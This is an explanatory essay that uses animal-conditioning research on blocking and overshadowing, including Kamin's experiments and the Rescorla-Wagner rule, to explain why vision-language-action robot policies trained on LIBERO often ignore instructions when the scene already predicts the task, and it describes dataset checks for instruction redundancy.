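# Why learned policies ignore instructions when another input already predicts the action

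## Blocking, overshadowing and machines that take instructions

A growing number of robots run on a policy, a learned mapping from inputs to actions, that takes in a camera image and a short instruction from a person. The image shows what the robot could do, and the instruction is meant to specify which of those things it should do, but the robot does not always follow it. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) put a policy called π0.5 in a simulated scene where it had learned to pick up the tomato sauce. They left the scene unchanged and asked for the BBQ sauce, which was also in view and within reach, but the robot still picked up the tomato sauce.

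Lack of skill does not explain this. *TGRPO* (2025), a paper on fine-tuning robot policies, reprints the benchmark's task list, which has the robot put BBQ sauce in a basket in one task and tomato sauce in another, so the training data covered both. But the two tasks used different scenes, and this arrangement of groceries only ever came with a request for tomato sauce. A policy could therefore get every demonstration of it right from the arrangement alone.

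A cue is any input that could predict the right action, such as the scene, the camera angle or the instruction itself. An instruction is redundant when the other inputs in the training data are enough to guess it, as they are here. A policy takes a scene shortcut when it chooses its action based on the scene instead of following the instruction.

Psychologists have studied the same pattern in animals since Pavlov. An animal that can already predict an event from one signal often learns little about a second signal that predicts it equally well. Psychologists call this overshadowing or blocking, depending on when the animal meets the two signals. Most of the evidence in machines comes from robot policies of 2025 and 2026, and much of it is from simulation.

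### A light, a tone and a shock

If a rat repeatedly receives a brief electric shock shortly after a signal, it eventually shows fear as soon as the signal comes on. Experimenters use the strength of this reaction to measure how much the rat has learned about the signal. The same experiment can be run with two signals, a light and a tone.

Overshadowing happens when an animal meets two cues together from the start and learns less about one of them than it would have if that cue had appeared alone. Testing for it therefore requires two groups. *Understanding the role of distance, direction and cue salience*, a modeling paper on how animals use landmarks, describes the usual design. One group of rats gets a tone and a light together, followed by a shock. The other gets only the light, followed by the same shock. Both groups are then tested with the light alone, and if the rats trained with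 both cues react less to it, the tone has overshadowed the light. A lack of pairings cannot explain the difference, because the shock followed the light in both groups.

*Classical Conditioning* (Eelen, 2018) recounts that Pavlov thought salience determined which signal overshadows the other, and that he judged salience by the kind of signal and its intensity. In practice, it is easier to define salience by its effect, as how fast a learner picks up a cue presented alone.

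In blocking, an animal first learns that the tone predicts the shock. Once it reacts reliably, the experimenter adds the light, so that tone and light come on together before every shock. The light now predicts the shock perfectly too. If the animal still learns little or nothing about the light because the tone already predicted the shock, the tone has blocked the light. The standard explanation, which the psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner later turned into a formula, is that animals learn from surprise, and the tone has already led the animal to expect the shock.

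Here too, a weak reaction to the light proves nothing without comparison groups. Kamin used three in *Predictability, Surprise, Attention, and Conditioning*, a paper for a 1967 symposium, though he used a noise where this example has a tone. The table lists the groups for both designs.

| Design | Group | First stage | Second stage | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overshadowing | Both cues | Tone and light, then shock | None | Light |
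| Overshadowing | Light only | Light, then shock | None | Light |
| Blocking | Tone first | Tone, then shock | Tone and light, then shock | Light |
| Blocking | No history | None | Tone and light, then shock | Light |
| Blocking | Tone throughout | Tone, then shock | Tone, then shock | Light |
| Blocking | Reverse order | Tone and light, then shock | Tone, then shock | Light |

The no-history group shows how much rats normally learn about the light from the joint trials. The tone-throughout group first sees the light at the test, so it shows how rats react to an unfamiliar light. If the blocked group reacts the same way, it has learned nothing about the light that the test can detect. The reverse-order group gets the same trials as the blocked group in the opposite order. If the blocked group shows less learning about the light than this group, the difference is due to the order of the trials,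 not the number of shocks or tones.

Neither design requires the light to be the cue that ends up weaker. An experimenter can just as well train the light first and test the tone.

### The same designs in a machine

In the robot case, the scene corresponds to the tone and the instruction to the light. The demonstrated movement corresponds to the shock because it is what the learner is trained to predict.

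Most robot policies learn from the scene and the instruction together. If either one would be enough to pick the right movement, the training has the same structure as an overshadowing experiment. The proper comparison is a second policy trained on tasks that only the instruction distinguishes, which corresponds to the rats that saw only the light.

Blocking requires one cue to predict the outcome before the other is introduced. Suppose a team has a policy that handles parts on a conveyor correctly from the camera image. The team then adds an instruction channel, through which a person tells the agent what to do, and continues training on the old recordings, each now captioned with what the robot did. Every caption matches what the policy would have done without it. The policy's errors are already small, so further training corrects very little and does little to make the output depend on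 the captions.

Blocking can also help a policy keep following instructions. A policy may already follow them well when a new visual cue enters the data, for example because the team filmed each task from its own angle. Blocking would then make the policy less likely to rely on the camera angle instead. It therefore undermines human control only when the policy learns to use the scene before it learns to use the instruction.

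Real training runs don't fit either design exactly. A rat in these experiments starts with no training on the light or the tone, whereas a modern robot policy starts from a model pretrained on many images and sentences. If that pretraining covered one cue better than the other, the better-covered cue has a head start when training on both begins. With a large head start, joint training has the design of an overshadowing experiment but may behave more like blocking. The distinction is also unclear in animals. Kamin suggested that overshadowing might be a form of blocking, in which the cue learned faster blocks the slower one within the same few trials.

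The tests differ as well. Researchers can show a rat the light without the tone, but a robot arm can do little without its camera, so they usually keep the image and give an instruction that conflicts with it. This measures cue dominance, meaning which cue the behavior follows when two cues conflict, and not how much the policy has learned about each cue. The robot that fetched the tomato sauce might have learned nothing about the instruction, or it might have learned a good deal and still followed the scene, and the grasp alone does not show which.

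Calling a training run "blocking" or "overshadowing" therefore describes only the order in which the cues became useful, and a network and a rat may still fail for different reasons.

### How a vision-language-action model works

The policies in question are mostly vision-language-action models (VLAs), which turn images and an instruction into robot movements. A VLA is built on a pretrained vision-language model, a network that has learned from large collections of images and text. OpenVLA, a typical example, has 7 billion parameters and was trained on a million robot episodes before it was adapted to any particular job, according to *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kim, Finn and Liang, 2025).

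In the version that Kim and colleagues describe, a vision encoder cuts each camera view into patches and produces 256 vectors, and a small network projects these into the space that the language model uses for words. The words of the instruction also become vectors. If the robot reports its joint angles and gripper state, those become one more vector. The language model processes all the vectors together as a single sequence. For each time step, it outputs seven numbers: three for the position of the hand, three for its orientation and one for the gripper. Many policies predict a chunk of several steps at once and carry it out before processing new camera images.

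The training method is imitation, or behavioral cloning. A person steers the robot through a task by remote control while the system records the image, the instruction and the action at every step. The policy then learns to output the recorded action when it gets the recorded inputs. In the simplest version the training loss is the average size of the error,

average of |π(o, l) − a|,

where o is the image, l the instruction, a the demonstrated action and π the policy.

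Nothing in this expression rewards following the instruction. Suppose some rule g recovers the instruction from the image in every training frame, so that l = g(o). Then for any policy π(o, l) that uses the instruction, the policy π′(o) = π(o, g(o)) uses only the image and makes exactly the same error on every training frame. The two policies can differ only when l ≠ g(o), which never happens in the training data. The loss is therefore the same for both, and which one the network learns depends on other factors, such as which cue it picks up sooner or what it had already learned.

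Training can favor other inputs over the instruction even when the instruction is not fully redundant. Kim and colleagues warned in early 2025 that policies may rely on accidental regularities in the images instead of the words, and they gave one reason why training has trouble preventing this. When a robot has to scoop a named ingredient into a bowl, the name may matter only when the robot has grasped the spoon and must choose where to dip it. For the rest of the episode, the right movement is the same whatever the ingredient, so most of the frames that enter the average don't test whether the policy has understood the request.

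The input is also imbalanced. In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out that a VLA typically receives dozens of language tokens, the units into which a model cuts its input, and hundreds or thousands of visual ones. They regard this as a risk to the influence of language. The count alone says little about how much influence language has, since a network can give a single word a great deal of weight.

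Five policies recur in the experiments:

- OpenVLA-OFT is OpenVLA after the fine-tuning recipe of Kim and colleagues, which makes it output a whole chunk of movements in one pass.
- π0, from the company Physical Intelligence, adds a separate "action expert" network that turns random noise into a chunk of movements in several small steps.
- π0.5 is its successor, which the company designed to cope with unfamiliar places.
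- GR00T, from Nvidia, joins a vision-language module to a second network that generates the motor commands.
- SmolVLA, from Hugging Face, is a small open model that a single graphics card can train.

The route from instruction to movement differs among these models. *Pri4R* (2026) contrasts two of the designs. In OpenVLA-OFT, a small network predicts the movements directly from the last layer of the language model. In the π models, the action expert uses the language model's internal states, but the image and language tokens cannot use information from the action tokens. A finding about one family is therefore weak evidence about another until someone repeats the experiment with the other.

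### The LIBERO benchmark

Most of the experiments use LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks for a single robot arm. Liu, Zhu and colleagues introduced it in *LIBERO* (2023) to study how robots carry knowledge from one task to the next. Human experts recorded 50 demonstrations of each task by remote control. VLA researchers mostly use four suites of ten tasks each and often train a separate policy on each suite, as Kim and colleagues did.

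Liu and colleagues designed the suites so that each one varies a different thing. As a side effect, the instruction matters in some suites and hardly at all in others. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, spell this out for three of the four:

| Suite | What differs between the ten tasks | What the instruction adds to the scene |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Only the goal; the objects and their places stay the same | The choice among all ten tasks |
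| Object | The item that goes into the basket, and the other items around it | Nothing: the layout predicts the task |
| Spatial | Where things stand at the start; the goal is always to put a bowl on a plate | Nothing: the layout predicts the task |
| Long | Longer tasks of mixed kinds | Outside Xie and Alanwar's comparison |

In the Goal suite, a policy that cannot read the instruction has no way to know whether to turn on the stove or put the bowl on it, for example. In the Object suite, the source of the tomato sauce example, each item to be fetched appears with its own set of neighboring objects, so the policy can identify the target from the scene alone. The Spatial suite has two identical bowls on the table, and the instruction specifies which one to take by its location. But each starting arrangement belongs to a single task, so the policy can also infer the correct bowl from the arrangement.

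The standard LIBERO evaluation tests the policy on the same tasks it trained on, each in its usual scene with its usual instruction. A policy could therefore get a perfect score on Object and Spatial without ever using the instruction. Only Goal requires the policy to use it.

Goal and Object come close to the two groups of an overshadowing experiment, because the instruction is the only useful cue in Goal and one of two in Object. But the suites also differ in their objects and in the movements they require, so a gap between them is less conclusive than a gap between two groups of rats that differ in one signal.

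LIBERO does suit this kind of work in one respect, because its simulator determines success by checking a logical condition, such as whether the bowl is in the drawer. An experimenter can check the conditions for every task possible in a scene, as Xie and Alanwar do, to find out which task the robot completed as well as whether it completed the right one.

### Setting the cues against each other

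In a swapped-instruction test, researchers keep the scene fixed, ask for another task that is possible in it, and record which task the policy performs. The request for BBQ sauce was such a test. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) had earlier used the same test under the name "goal replacement", and Fang and colleagues built LIBERO-CF, a collection of 50 tasks for it.

A crossed test pairs an instruction with a visual cue that appeared with a different instruction in training. Xie and Alanwar added a colored square to a corner of every training image, with a different color for each of ten tasks, so that at test time they could show one task's color while giving another task's instruction.

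Someone who trains such a policy can use conditioning research to make first guesses about which cue will dominate. The next step is to check the dataset for redundant instructions, which are easier to find there than in a finished robot. If the instruction has to stay redundant, the trainer needs to predict which cue the policy will learn and use a training method that favors the instruction. Tests then show whether changing the instruction changes the behavior. If it doesn't, the trainer has to find out whether the policy never learned the instruction or learned it but acts on the scene instead, and choose a repair accordingly. A policy that passes every test can still stop responding to instructions later, when users fine-tune it on a few demonstrations of their own.

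## What conditioning research says about competing cues

Kamin's blocking experiment contradicted what was then the usual account of conditioning, that an animal learns about any signal that regularly comes just before an important event.

He first trained hungry rats to press a bar for food at a steady rate. He then turned on a noise, a light or both for three minutes at a time and ended each signal with a half-second shock. A rat that expects a shock presses less, so he measured fear with a suppression ratio:

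ratio = presses during the signal ÷ (presses during the signal + presses in the three minutes before it)

A ratio of 0.50 means the signal did not change how fast the rat pressed, and a ratio near 0 means the rat stopped pressing. The table shows the median ratio when each group got the light alone for the first time after training. Every training trial ended in a shock.

| Group | First stage | Second stage | Ratio for the light |
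|---|---|---|---|
| Noise first | 16 trials with noise | 8 trials with both | 0.45 |
| No history | None | 8 trials with both | 0.05 |
| Noise throughout | 24 trials with noise | None | 0.44 |
| Reverse order | 8 trials with both | 16 trials with noise | 0.25 |

In Kamin's experiment, eight trials that paired a noise and a light with shock made the light frightening to rats with no earlier training. Rats that had already learned that the noise predicted shock got the same eight trials, but afterwards they reacted to the light no more than rats that had never seen it. Another group got the joint trials first and the noise-only trials second. These rats reacted to the light more strongly than those trained on the noise first, even though four days had passed since their last trial with the light. Kamin got the same pattern when he swapped the two signals, so earlier training with the light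 could also block learning about the noise.

Kamin's *"Attention-like" Processes in Classical Conditioning* reports that only four noise trials produced a partial block, with a ratio of 0.26 for the light. Giving the rats 24 joint trials instead of 8 left the ratio at 0.45, so further joint training did not weaken the block. Kamin prevented the block by playing the noise without shock until the rats stopped fearing it, but this worked only before the joint trials, not after them.

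The rats noticed the light. Across 153 of them, the median suppression ratio rose from 0.02 on the last noise trial to 0.15 when the light first joined the noise, before they could have learned anything from the shock on that trial. They also learned a little about the light, because when Kamin later paired it alone with shock, blocked rats learned faster than rats that had never seen it (median ratios of 0.28 and 0.38, respectively, over four trials). Rats given only one joint trial did just as well as rats given eight. Kamin attributed this to surprise, since the shock was slightly unexpected on the first joint trial but not after that.

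Kamin also used this method to study overshadowing. When he trained new rats with the light and a quiet noise together, they feared the light (0.03) and nearly ignored the noise (0.42). With a louder noise, they learned about both. The rats could have ignored the quiet noise because it was less intense than the light, or because they learn about quiet noises more slowly. To separate these explanations, he raised the shock from 1 to 4 milliamperes. Rats then learned quickly about every signal, including the quiet noise, and the overshadowing disappeared. The difference in learning speed therefore mattered more than the difference in intensity, which supports measuring salience by learning speed.

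### Cues that add information

If animals don't learn about a blocked cue because it adds no information, they should learn about it once it does. Kamin tested this by raising the shock to 4 milliamperes when he added the light to the noise. The rats learned to fear the light, with a suppression ratio of 0.14, compared with 0.45 when the shock stayed weak throughout. Rats that got the strong shock from the start, with noise first and then both signals, still showed blocking (0.36), so the learning depended on the change in shock and not on its strength alone. Psychologists call this effect unblocking.

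The rats learned even faster when the light meant that no shock would come. After one trial with the noise and light together and no shock, their ratio for the pair was 0.31, while rats that had heard the noise alone without shock were still at 0.02. For the conveyor policy described earlier, the equivalent of unblocking would be recordings that pair the instruction with a movement the image does not predict.

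A learner can also respond less to a cue because of a rival cue that had no earlier training. Wagner and colleagues showed this in a 1968 experiment described in *The fate of redundant cues* (Jones and Pearce, 2014). Rats received a signal X together with either A or B. In one group, the outcome always followed AX and never followed BX. In the other group, it followed each pair half the time. The outcome followed X equally often in both groups, but rats responded to X much less in the first group, where A and B predicted whether the outcome would follow. This relative-validity effect implies that how often an instruction accompanies the right movement is a poor guide to how much a learner will rely on it, because that also depends on the other cues.

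### The Rescorla-Wagner rule

Rescorla and Wagner published their formula in 1972. After each trial, the strength of every cue that was present changes by

ΔV = αβ(λ − ΣV)

Fixman, Abati and colleagues (2026), in *PALMS*, a simulator for conditioning models, explain the symbols as follows:

- V is the strength of a cue, meaning how strongly it predicts the outcome, and ΔV is the change in V on one trial.
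- α is the salience of the cue, which stays constant.
- β is a learning rate that depends on the outcome, such as the strength of the shock.
- λ is the most strength the outcome can support. It is zero on a trial without the outcome.
- ΣV is the total strength of all the cues present on that trial.

The part in brackets is the prediction error. Rescorla and Wagner calculated it by comparing the outcome with the sum of the predictions from all the cues on a trial, whereas earlier formulas used the prediction from one cue at a time. The cues therefore share one error, and learning about any of them stops when the sum matches the outcome.

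Suppose a policy's scene input has a salience of 0.4 and its instruction has a salience of 0.1, and let β and λ equal 1. If the instruction is the only cue, its associative strength closes a tenth of the remaining gap to 1.0 on each trial. It reaches 0.88 after 20 trials and then approaches 1.0, so low salience slows learning but does not limit the final strength.

If both cues are present from the start, the scene gains 0.4 on the first trial and the instruction 0.1. That halves the error, so on the second trial they gain 0.2 and 0.05. The scene always gains four times as much, so the instruction has only 0.2 when the total reaches 1.0, an effect called overshadowing.

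In blocking, the scene is first trained alone, and after six trials its associative strength is about 0.95 out of a maximum of 1. When the instruction is added, only 0.05 is left to learn. The scene gains four fifths of that, and the instruction ends at 0.01.

| Training | Final strength of scene | Final strength of instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction alone | Absent | 1.00 |
| Both from the start | 0.80 | 0.20 |
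| Scene alone to 0.95, then both | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Instruction alone to 0.95, then both | 0.04 | 0.96 |

The last row shows that a head start can outweigh a fourfold disadvantage in salience, but the instruction then needs more training, about 29 trials, to reach 0.95.

The rule also covers unblocking. If a stronger outcome raises λ from 1 to 2 when the instruction is added, the gap is 1.05 instead of 0.05, and the instruction ends with an associative strength of 0.21.

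The Rescorla-Wagner rule has more trouble explaining relative validity. With equal saliences and one value of β, X's associative strength ends at about one third in both of Wagner's groups, so the rule predicts no difference between them. To produce the difference, a modeler has to assume that more learning occurs on trials with the outcome than on trials without it, and Fixman and colleagues let users of their simulator set two values of β for this reason. If β is twice as large on trials with the outcome, X's strength ends near 0.44 in the group with uncertain outcomes and stays at 0.33 in the other.

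### Why the rule also describes a simple machine

The rule matters for machine learning because it is the same calculation as gradient descent, the standard way to train a network, applied to the simplest kind of predictor. Suppose a machine multiplies each input xᵢ by a weight wᵢ and adds up the results. Its squared error on one trial is

E = ½(λ − Σwᵢxᵢ)²

Gradient descent changes each weight in the direction that reduces E, by a step proportional to the slope. With a step size η, this gives

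Δwᵢ = ηxᵢ(λ − Σwᵢxᵢ)

If xᵢ is 1 when cue i is present and 0 when it is absent, this is the Rescorla-Wagner rule with η in place of αβ. Sutton and Barto pointed out in 1981 that the rule matches one engineers had used since 1960 (Qiao, 2025, *Attention as Conditioning*).

Salience also has a counterpart in this machine. Call a cue's contribution to the prediction Vᵢ = wᵢxᵢ. Multiplying the equation above by xᵢ gives

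ΔVᵢ = ηxᵢ²(λ − ΣV)

The salience of a cue is therefore proportional to the square of its input. A scene signal twice as large as the instruction signal would produce the four-to-one split in the example. So would four scene inputs that were each as large as the instruction input and all carried the same information. This partly supports the worry that a VLA's many visual tokens outweigh its few words, but only for a model that cannot learn to rescale its inputs.

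Under the rule, how much a linear policy relies on a redundant instruction depends on the policy's initial weights and how fast it learns each cue. The training loss alone doesn't determine this. Deep networks also learn how to represent their inputs, so their results can differ.

Qiao applied the comparison to linear transformers, language models that keep a fixed-size memory and update it as they process text, without changing their weights. The simplest version, which psychologists would call Hebbian, adds every new association to the memory at full strength. A version called DeltaNet adds only the difference between the memory's prediction and the actual outcome. This update matches the Rescorla-Wagner rule term for term, except that the outcome is a list of numbers instead of a single number.

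From this Qiao derives how strong blocking should be. Let α be the learning rate and p the number of trials with the first cue alone. Each trial leaves a fraction 1 − α of the error, so the error remaining when the second cue arrives is (1 − α)ᵖ of the original. The second cue then learns from that remainder exactly as an unblocked cue would learn from the whole. Its response is therefore (1 − α)ᵖ times the normal one, and the proportion lost to blocking is

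1 − (1 − α)ᵖ

With a learning rate of 0.3 and eight trials of the first cue alone, the loss is 94%. The formula does not include the number of joint trials, which fits Kamin's finding that 24 joint trials had no more effect than 8. For the Hebbian version, the loss is exactly zero. The derivation assumes that the two cues have nothing in common and that the memory never fades. If it fades, the first cue weakens during the joint trials and blocks less learning about the second.

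Qiao then trained small models on general association tasks and tested them for blocking, which was absent from their training. On an index where zero means no blocking, DeltaNet scored 0.26 and the Hebbian version 0.02. Softmax attention, which most language models use, scored 0.006. But Qiao studied what a model learns within one input, while a policy learns its scene shortcuts through changes to its weights, so the low score does not show that a robot policy with softmax attention is safe from blocking.

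### Explanations based on attention

Kamin began with a different idea, that a rat attending to the noise pays no attention to the light. He found that rats noticed the light on the first joint trial, which ruled out the simplest version of this idea, but they might still have stopped attending to the light once it proved redundant. Two later theories develop this idea. "Attention" here means how readily an animal learns about a cue, and is unrelated to the attention layers of a transformer.

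In the theory that Mackintosh published in 1975, an animal pays more attention to a cue that predicts the outcome better than the other cues present, and less to one that predicts it worse. A blocked light loses attention because the noise is the better predictor. Pearce and Hall proposed nearly the opposite in 1980: animals attend to cues whose consequences still surprise them. A blocked light loses attention because nothing surprising ever follows it. In a later version of their theory that Fixman and colleagues implement, the new attention to a cue is

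α(new) = γ|λ − ΣV| + (1 − γ)α(old)

where ΣV is the net prediction from all the cues present and γ sets how much the latest surprise counts against the older ones.

Both theories explain blocking, but they disagree about how quickly an animal will learn something new about a cue that has long been a reliable predictor. Mackintosh would expect fast learning, and Pearce and Hall would expect slow learning. Fixman and colleagues note that experiments support each side. One proposed compromise, Le Pelley's hybrid model, multiplies the two kinds of attention together.

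There is direct evidence that attention changes. *Selectivity in associative learning* (Boddez, Haesen and colleagues, 2014) reviews eye-tracking studies in which people looked less at blocked cues, and less still as training went on. It also cites experiments in which blocking a cue slowed later learning about it, even when it now predicted a different outcome. *Dynamic salience as a basis for behavioural meta-malleability* (Sosa and Treviño, 2026) describes how untrained rats rear up toward a light or touch it when it comes on. They do so less when the light keeps appearing alone and more when food follows it, which a constant α cannot capture.

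The Rescorla-Wagner rule and Mackintosh's theory make different predictions about learning after someone corrects the training data. Under the Rescorla-Wagner rule, a policy learns little about an instruction while it is redundant, but the instruction is no harder to learn later, provided the new data produce errors that only the instruction can fix. Under Mackintosh's theory, the earlier redundancy would also slow that later learning. Past redundancy does not have this effect in plain gradient descent on a linear predictor, so if a policy learned more slowly from a formerly redundant instruction than from a new one, the difference would need another explanation.

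Reasoning may also explain blocking in people. Someone who expects two causes together to produce a larger effect than one, but sees no increase, can infer that the added cue does nothing. Boddez and colleagues report that telling people whether effects add up changes how much blocking they show, and that giving them a second task at the same time reduces it. Alternatively, animals may learn about the blocked cue but compare it with the stronger one when they respond. If so, the response to the blocked cue could recover without new training on that cue.

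### How reliable is blocking?

Researchers have reported blocking in snails, honeybees, goldfish, rats and people. But in 2016 Maes and colleagues published 15 experiments with rats and mice, none of which showed it, and questioned whether blocking should remain a standard test for theories of learning.

Seraganian (2022), in *Strawman argument characterises critique of Kamin blocking effect*, recounts the dispute that followed, which is mostly about the signals Maes and colleagues chose. Soto replied in 2018 that ten of the experiments used two sounds as the competing cues. If the sounds resemble each other, fear of the first carries over to the second and hides any blocking. In three others, the comparison group hardly reacted to the added cue either, so there was no learning for the first cue to block. Maes and colleagues answered that the result was still negative without those three,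 and that the similarity of the sounds should not matter much because one was familiar and the other new. Seraganian counters that the study they cite for this found that carryover was reduced but still present.

Seraganian adds that Maes and colleagues averaged over as many as ten test trials without the outcome, whereas Kamin analyzed only the first trial. Over repeated trials, both groups would gradually stop responding and become more alike. The objection is reasonable, but it cannot explain the first of the 15 experiments, in which both groups feared the added tone about as much as the measure allows, with average ratios of 0.02. Seraganian attributes that result to the pulsing tone being much more salient than the light the rats already knew. Under the Rescorla-Wagner rule, a more salient cue takes a larger share of the remaining error, but little error should remain if the light already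 predicted the outcome well. The explanation therefore works only if the first stage of training was incomplete, and Seraganian does suggest that a diffuse house light may have been a weak signal.

Experiments with people are also mixed:

- Nazlı, Ferrari and colleagues (2024), in *Forward and backward blocking in statistical learning*, had people sort pictures that earlier pictures secretly predicted. In a preregistered experiment with 50 participants, the supposedly blocked pictures sped up responses more than the control pictures did.
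- Deery and Commins (2025), in *Equidistant Landmarks Fail to Produce the Blocking Effect in Spatial Learning*, had 60 adults find a hidden target in a virtual pool. Those who had first learned one landmark used a second one about as well as the two comparison groups did.
- *Excessive teleological thinking is driven by aberrant associations* (2023) did find blocking when 200 people judged which foods caused an allergy, but the effect was small, at 0.15 standard deviations.

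Nazlı and colleagues found backward blocking, in which people who see two cues together, and then one of them alone, come to rely less on the other. The original Rescorla-Wagner rule cannot produce this because it updates only the weights of cues that are present. Qiao's DeltaNet cannot produce it either, but a learner that refits all its past data at once can.

This evidence shows that blocking depends on conditions, probably including two clearly different cues and thorough training on the first. It doesn't show that Kamin's result was a mistake. Whether a policy will block an instruction added late in training therefore needs to be tested.

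### The redundancy effect

A more serious problem for the rule comes from experiments that do find blocking. Jones and Pearce compared two kinds of useless cue in the same rats, using sugar water as the outcome. The rats got four kinds of trial in mixed order:

- A, then sugar water
- A and X, then sugar water
- B and Y, then sugar water
- C and Y, then nothing

X is a blocked cue because it appears with A, which already predicts sugar water. Y is uninformative because it comes equally often with and without sugar water, while B signals that sugar water will follow and C signals that it won't. Under the Rescorla-Wagner rule, the associative strength of A should end at 1 and that of X at 0. If all the cues are equally salient, B should end at two thirds, C at minus one third and Y at one third. The rule therefore predicts that rats will respond more to Y than to X.

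The rats in fact responded more to X than to Y. Pearce and colleagues had found this in rats and pigeons, and other researchers had found it in people. In those earlier experiments Y appeared twice as often as X, which might have made the animals pay less attention to it, so Jones and Pearce showed the two equally often. The difference was clear in the first test and absent in the second, but it was still present in the average of the two. A second experiment with separate groups of rats found the same difference.

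Jones and Pearce also tested the idea that animals learn about each cue separately and compare them only when responding. On that view, rats respond less to X than to B because X's partner, A, is a strong predictor and B's partner, Y, is a weak one. To reverse this difference between the partners, they gave the rats sugar water after Y and nothing after A. The rats still responded more to B than to X. Jones and Pearce suggest instead that a cue's influence depends on its own relationship with the outcome and on how much attention it gets.

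This is evidence against the rule as a theory of how rats learn, but the rule still describes gradient descent in a linear predictor because the two match algebraically. A linear predictor trained on the same four kinds of trial would rely more on Y, so rats are a poor guide to how machines learn from this kind of data.

### Instructions and occasion setting

The main limit of the analogy is that the right response to an instruction depends on the scene. "Pick up the BBQ sauce" means reaching left in one scene and right in another. This makes an instruction more like an occasion setter than like Kamin's light. An occasion setter is a cue that indicates what another cue means on a given occasion, instead of predicting the outcome by itself.

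The difference shows up in the arithmetic. Take two scenes: in scene 1 the BBQ sauce is on the left and the tomato sauce on the right, and in scene 2 they are the other way around. Score reaching left as 1 and reaching right as −1, and suppose that the policy adds the strength of the scene (S₁ or S₂) to the strength of the request (B for BBQ sauce, T for tomato sauce). It would need

S₁ + B = 1

S₂ + T = 1

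S₁ + T = −1

S₂ + B = −1

Adding the first two lines gives S₁ + S₂ + B + T = 2, and adding the last two gives −2 for the same sum, so no set of strengths can satisfy all four. An additive rule does best by giving every cue a strength of zero, even though the instruction decides which way to reach in both scenes.

The usual fix is to add a configural cue, an extra input that is present only for one combination, such as scene 1 with the request for BBQ sauce. Fixman and colleagues include this option in their simulator. The added cue solves these four cases but doesn't help with a third scene, so a useful policy has to learn something more general about how words relate to objects. Competition can still prevent the policy from learning a configural cue. If scene 1 only ever came with the request for tomato sauce, the cue for that combination would be present exactly when the scene was, making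 it as redundant as the instruction.

This also limits how far a trainer can apply the worked example. In the example, the instruction has its own salience and reaches 1.0 when trained alone, but no one can train a robot to fetch a bottle from words without a scene. The nearest measurement is how fast a policy learns tasks that can be told apart only by the instruction, and that includes learning to combine the words with the image.

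Kamin ran one experiment that comes close to this situation. Shock followed the noise and light together but not the noise alone, so only the light reliably predicted shock. Rats that got these trials from the start learned to fear the light, with a suppression ratio of 0.13. Other rats first had 16 trials in which shock always followed the noise. Over the next 16 mixed trials they never learned to tell the two cases apart, and afterwards they showed no fear of the light. The rule predicts that they would have learned to fear it, because each noise without shock should have weakened the noise's association with shock and let the light's association grow. With learning rates of 0.3 for both signals, the light's associative strength would have reached about 0.6 by the end. Learning that a light signals shock is easier than learning to follow an instruction, but earlier training on the noise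 still kept the rats from learning it in those 16 trials.

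## Checking and changing the training data so that the instruction matters

Before training a policy, a trainer can check whether an instruction is redundant by using information theory to measure how well the scene alone predicts it.

### How much an instruction can add

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. If instruction l has probability p(l) in the training data, the entropy of the instructions is

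H(L) = −Σ p(l) log₂ p(l)

A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and a choice among ten equally likely instructions has log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits. The conditional entropy H(L | S) is the average uncertainty about the instruction L that remains once the scene S is known. To calculate it, a trainer computes the entropy of the instructions within each scene and averages the results, weighting each scene by its share of the demonstrations.

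The conditional mutual information I(L; A | S) measures how much the instruction reveals about the action A to someone who already sees the scene. By definition,

I(L; A | S) = H(L | S) − H(L | S, A)

The last term is the uncertainty about the instruction that remains after seeing both the scene and the action. It cannot be negative, so

I(L; A | S) ≤ H(L | S)

An instruction can therefore add no more information than the scene leaves open.

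If each scene has only one task, as in LIBERO's Object suite, H(L | S) is 0 bits and the instruction adds no information. If ten equally likely tasks share one scene, as in the Goal suite, it is 3.32 bits. If 90% of a dataset's demonstrations come from one-task scenes and 10% from a ten-task scene, the average is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 3.32 = 0.33 bits. A dataset in which every scene has two tasks, one of them in 94% of the demonstrations, also averages 0.33 bits. But in the 90/10 mix, the instruction matters a great deal in one scene and not at all in the others, so a trainer should check each scene as well as the average.

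H(L | S) is easy to overestimate. Paraphrases raise it without adding information about what the policy should do, so a trainer should count tasks rather than sentences. The scene must also include every input the policy receives besides the instruction. If a team films two tasks at the same table but from different camera positions, H(L | S) is 0 bits because the camera position identifies the task. H(L | S) also falls once the robot has grasped an object, so its value at the start matters most.

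Counting works in a simulator with a few fixed layouts, but not with real photographs, because no two are identical. An alternative is to train a classifier to predict the task from the first image of each episode. If it does well on episodes it has not seen, the instruction is largely redundant. Low accuracy is inconclusive, because the classifier may just be poor.

In *LangForce*, which also proposes a training method, Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026) made a similar measurement on LIBERO Goal. They tested how well two trained policies could predict the instruction from the image, and got 8.51 nats per token for an ordinary policy and 9.47 for their own (a nat is 1.44 bits, and a higher number means worse prediction). They took the higher number as a sign that their policy had kept a healthy uncertainty about the task. But if LIBERO Goal's ten instructions are equally likely, the uncertainty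 is only 2.3 nats for the whole sentence. The measurement therefore mostly shows how bad both models had become at predicting text. It also can't be a property of the dataset, because it depends on the policy.

### Training a policy without instructions

A more practical check is to train a policy on the images alone, with every instruction blanked out, and compare it with a normally trained one. If the two succeed equally often on the test, the test does not require the instruction.

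Training a policy without instructions differs from hiding the instruction from a finished policy. Parekh, Vitsakis and colleagues (2024) tested the latter in *Investigating the Role of Instruction Variety and Task Difficulty in Robotic Manipulation Tasks*, using VIMA-Bench, a simulated benchmark whose prompts mix words with pictures of objects. One policy succeeded in 82.7% of the easiest tests with normal prompts, 56.7% when random words replaced the text, and 36.3% when the words were missing, though the pictures remained in the prompt. Part of the drop may have occurred because the policy never saw such prompts in training. A policy trained without instructions avoids this problem, so its score shows how much can be done with the other inputs alone.

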